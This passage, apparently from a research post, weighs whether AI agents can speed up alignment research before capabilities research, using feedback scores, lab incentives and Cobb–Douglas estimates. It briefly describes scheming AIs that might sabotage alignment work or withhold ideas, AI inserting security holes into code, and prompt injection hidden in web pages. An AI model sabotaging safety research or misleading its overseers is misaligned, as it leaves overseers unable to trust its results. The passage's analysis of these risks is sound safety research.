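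This conflicts less than it seems to with the claim that alignment is short of researchers. Wen and colleagues also expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They found that people needed far less time to understand and check the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. Agents would therefore relieve the shortage at first, then add less as unanswered design questions accumulated. Africa's timetable may be too slow, because the note dates from March and agents have since become much better at choosing experiments, at least when they have a score to aim for.

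In the January forecast, most capabilities research reaches a tenfold speed-up before safety research does, largely because capabilities researchers get clearer feedback. The capabilities areas average 7.5 for feedback, and the safety areas average 3.4. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives feedback and compute needs the same weight, and safety's disadvantage in feedback slightly outweighs its advantage in needing less compute. Most of the remaining difference comes from safety's greater need for new insights, the danger that misaligned AI would sabotage safety work, and companies' weaker incentive to automate it. The weaker incentive makes up about a quarter of the overall gap, and a lab that diverts agents to alignment work has already decided to change it.

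One commenter replied to the forecast that feedback in capabilities research will get worse. When an AI can do week-long tasks well, researchers need week-long tests to see whether a new version is better, unless they find a good shortcut. Much alignment research can keep using short tests. The commenter accepted that researchers can still measure training efficiency without long tasks, and can judge a model's initial training by how well it predicts text. Both are large parts of capabilities research, so the gap in feedback between capabilities and alignment research would shrink but not close.

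Another commenter pointed out that some alignment work benefits from quantity. Researchers who test safeguards can use thousands of examples of an AI inserting a security hole into code, even if most would fool only an amateur. This kind of work could keep many agents with mediocre judgement busy.

Carlsmith's answer is more ambitious. Agents could first do a great deal of experimental alignment research, including tests of how well people can judge AI research with AI help, and the results would make it safer to give agents conceptual work. Anthropic chose the weak-supervisor problem with a similar aim, since a general solution could help train agents to assess work that has no clear score. This sequence makes sense, but it takes time, and one method's failure to transfer to Sonnet 4 suggests that the first step is unfinished. It also depends on agents that aren't trying to mislead anyone.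 Carlsmith warns that scheming AIs, which secretly pursue power, might sabotage alignment research or hold back their best ideas. A lab that took this seriously would have to use more labor and chips to check each result.

### Alignment work that improves products

Some alignment research also makes models more useful, which lowers the net capability cost of diverting agents to it. For example, getting agents to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages is a safety problem that businesses also want solved. The failed test on Sonnet 4 used data about which answers people found helpful, so success might have directly improved the product.

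Suppose a lab diverts 20% of its research labor, and the diverted agents still contribute a quarter as much to capabilities as before (an invented share). This has the same effect on capabilities as removing 15% of the labor. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, algorithmic progress slows by 7.8% instead of 10.6%. For the lab with a hundred times its starting labor and a ρ of −0.4, the slowdown falls from 3.1% to 2.3%.

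The size of this benefit probably depends on which alignment problems the lab chooses. Agents are best at problems with a clear score, which are often the ones closest to ordinary product work. A lab that assigned its agents to those problems would lose less capabilities progress, but it might also neglect problems that no customer will pay it to solve. In Gan's model, a lab can commit a constant share of compute to safety before it knows how productive safety research will be, and lose little by doing so. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities, because some of the compute the lab set aside to prepare for dangerous capabilities then brings them closer.
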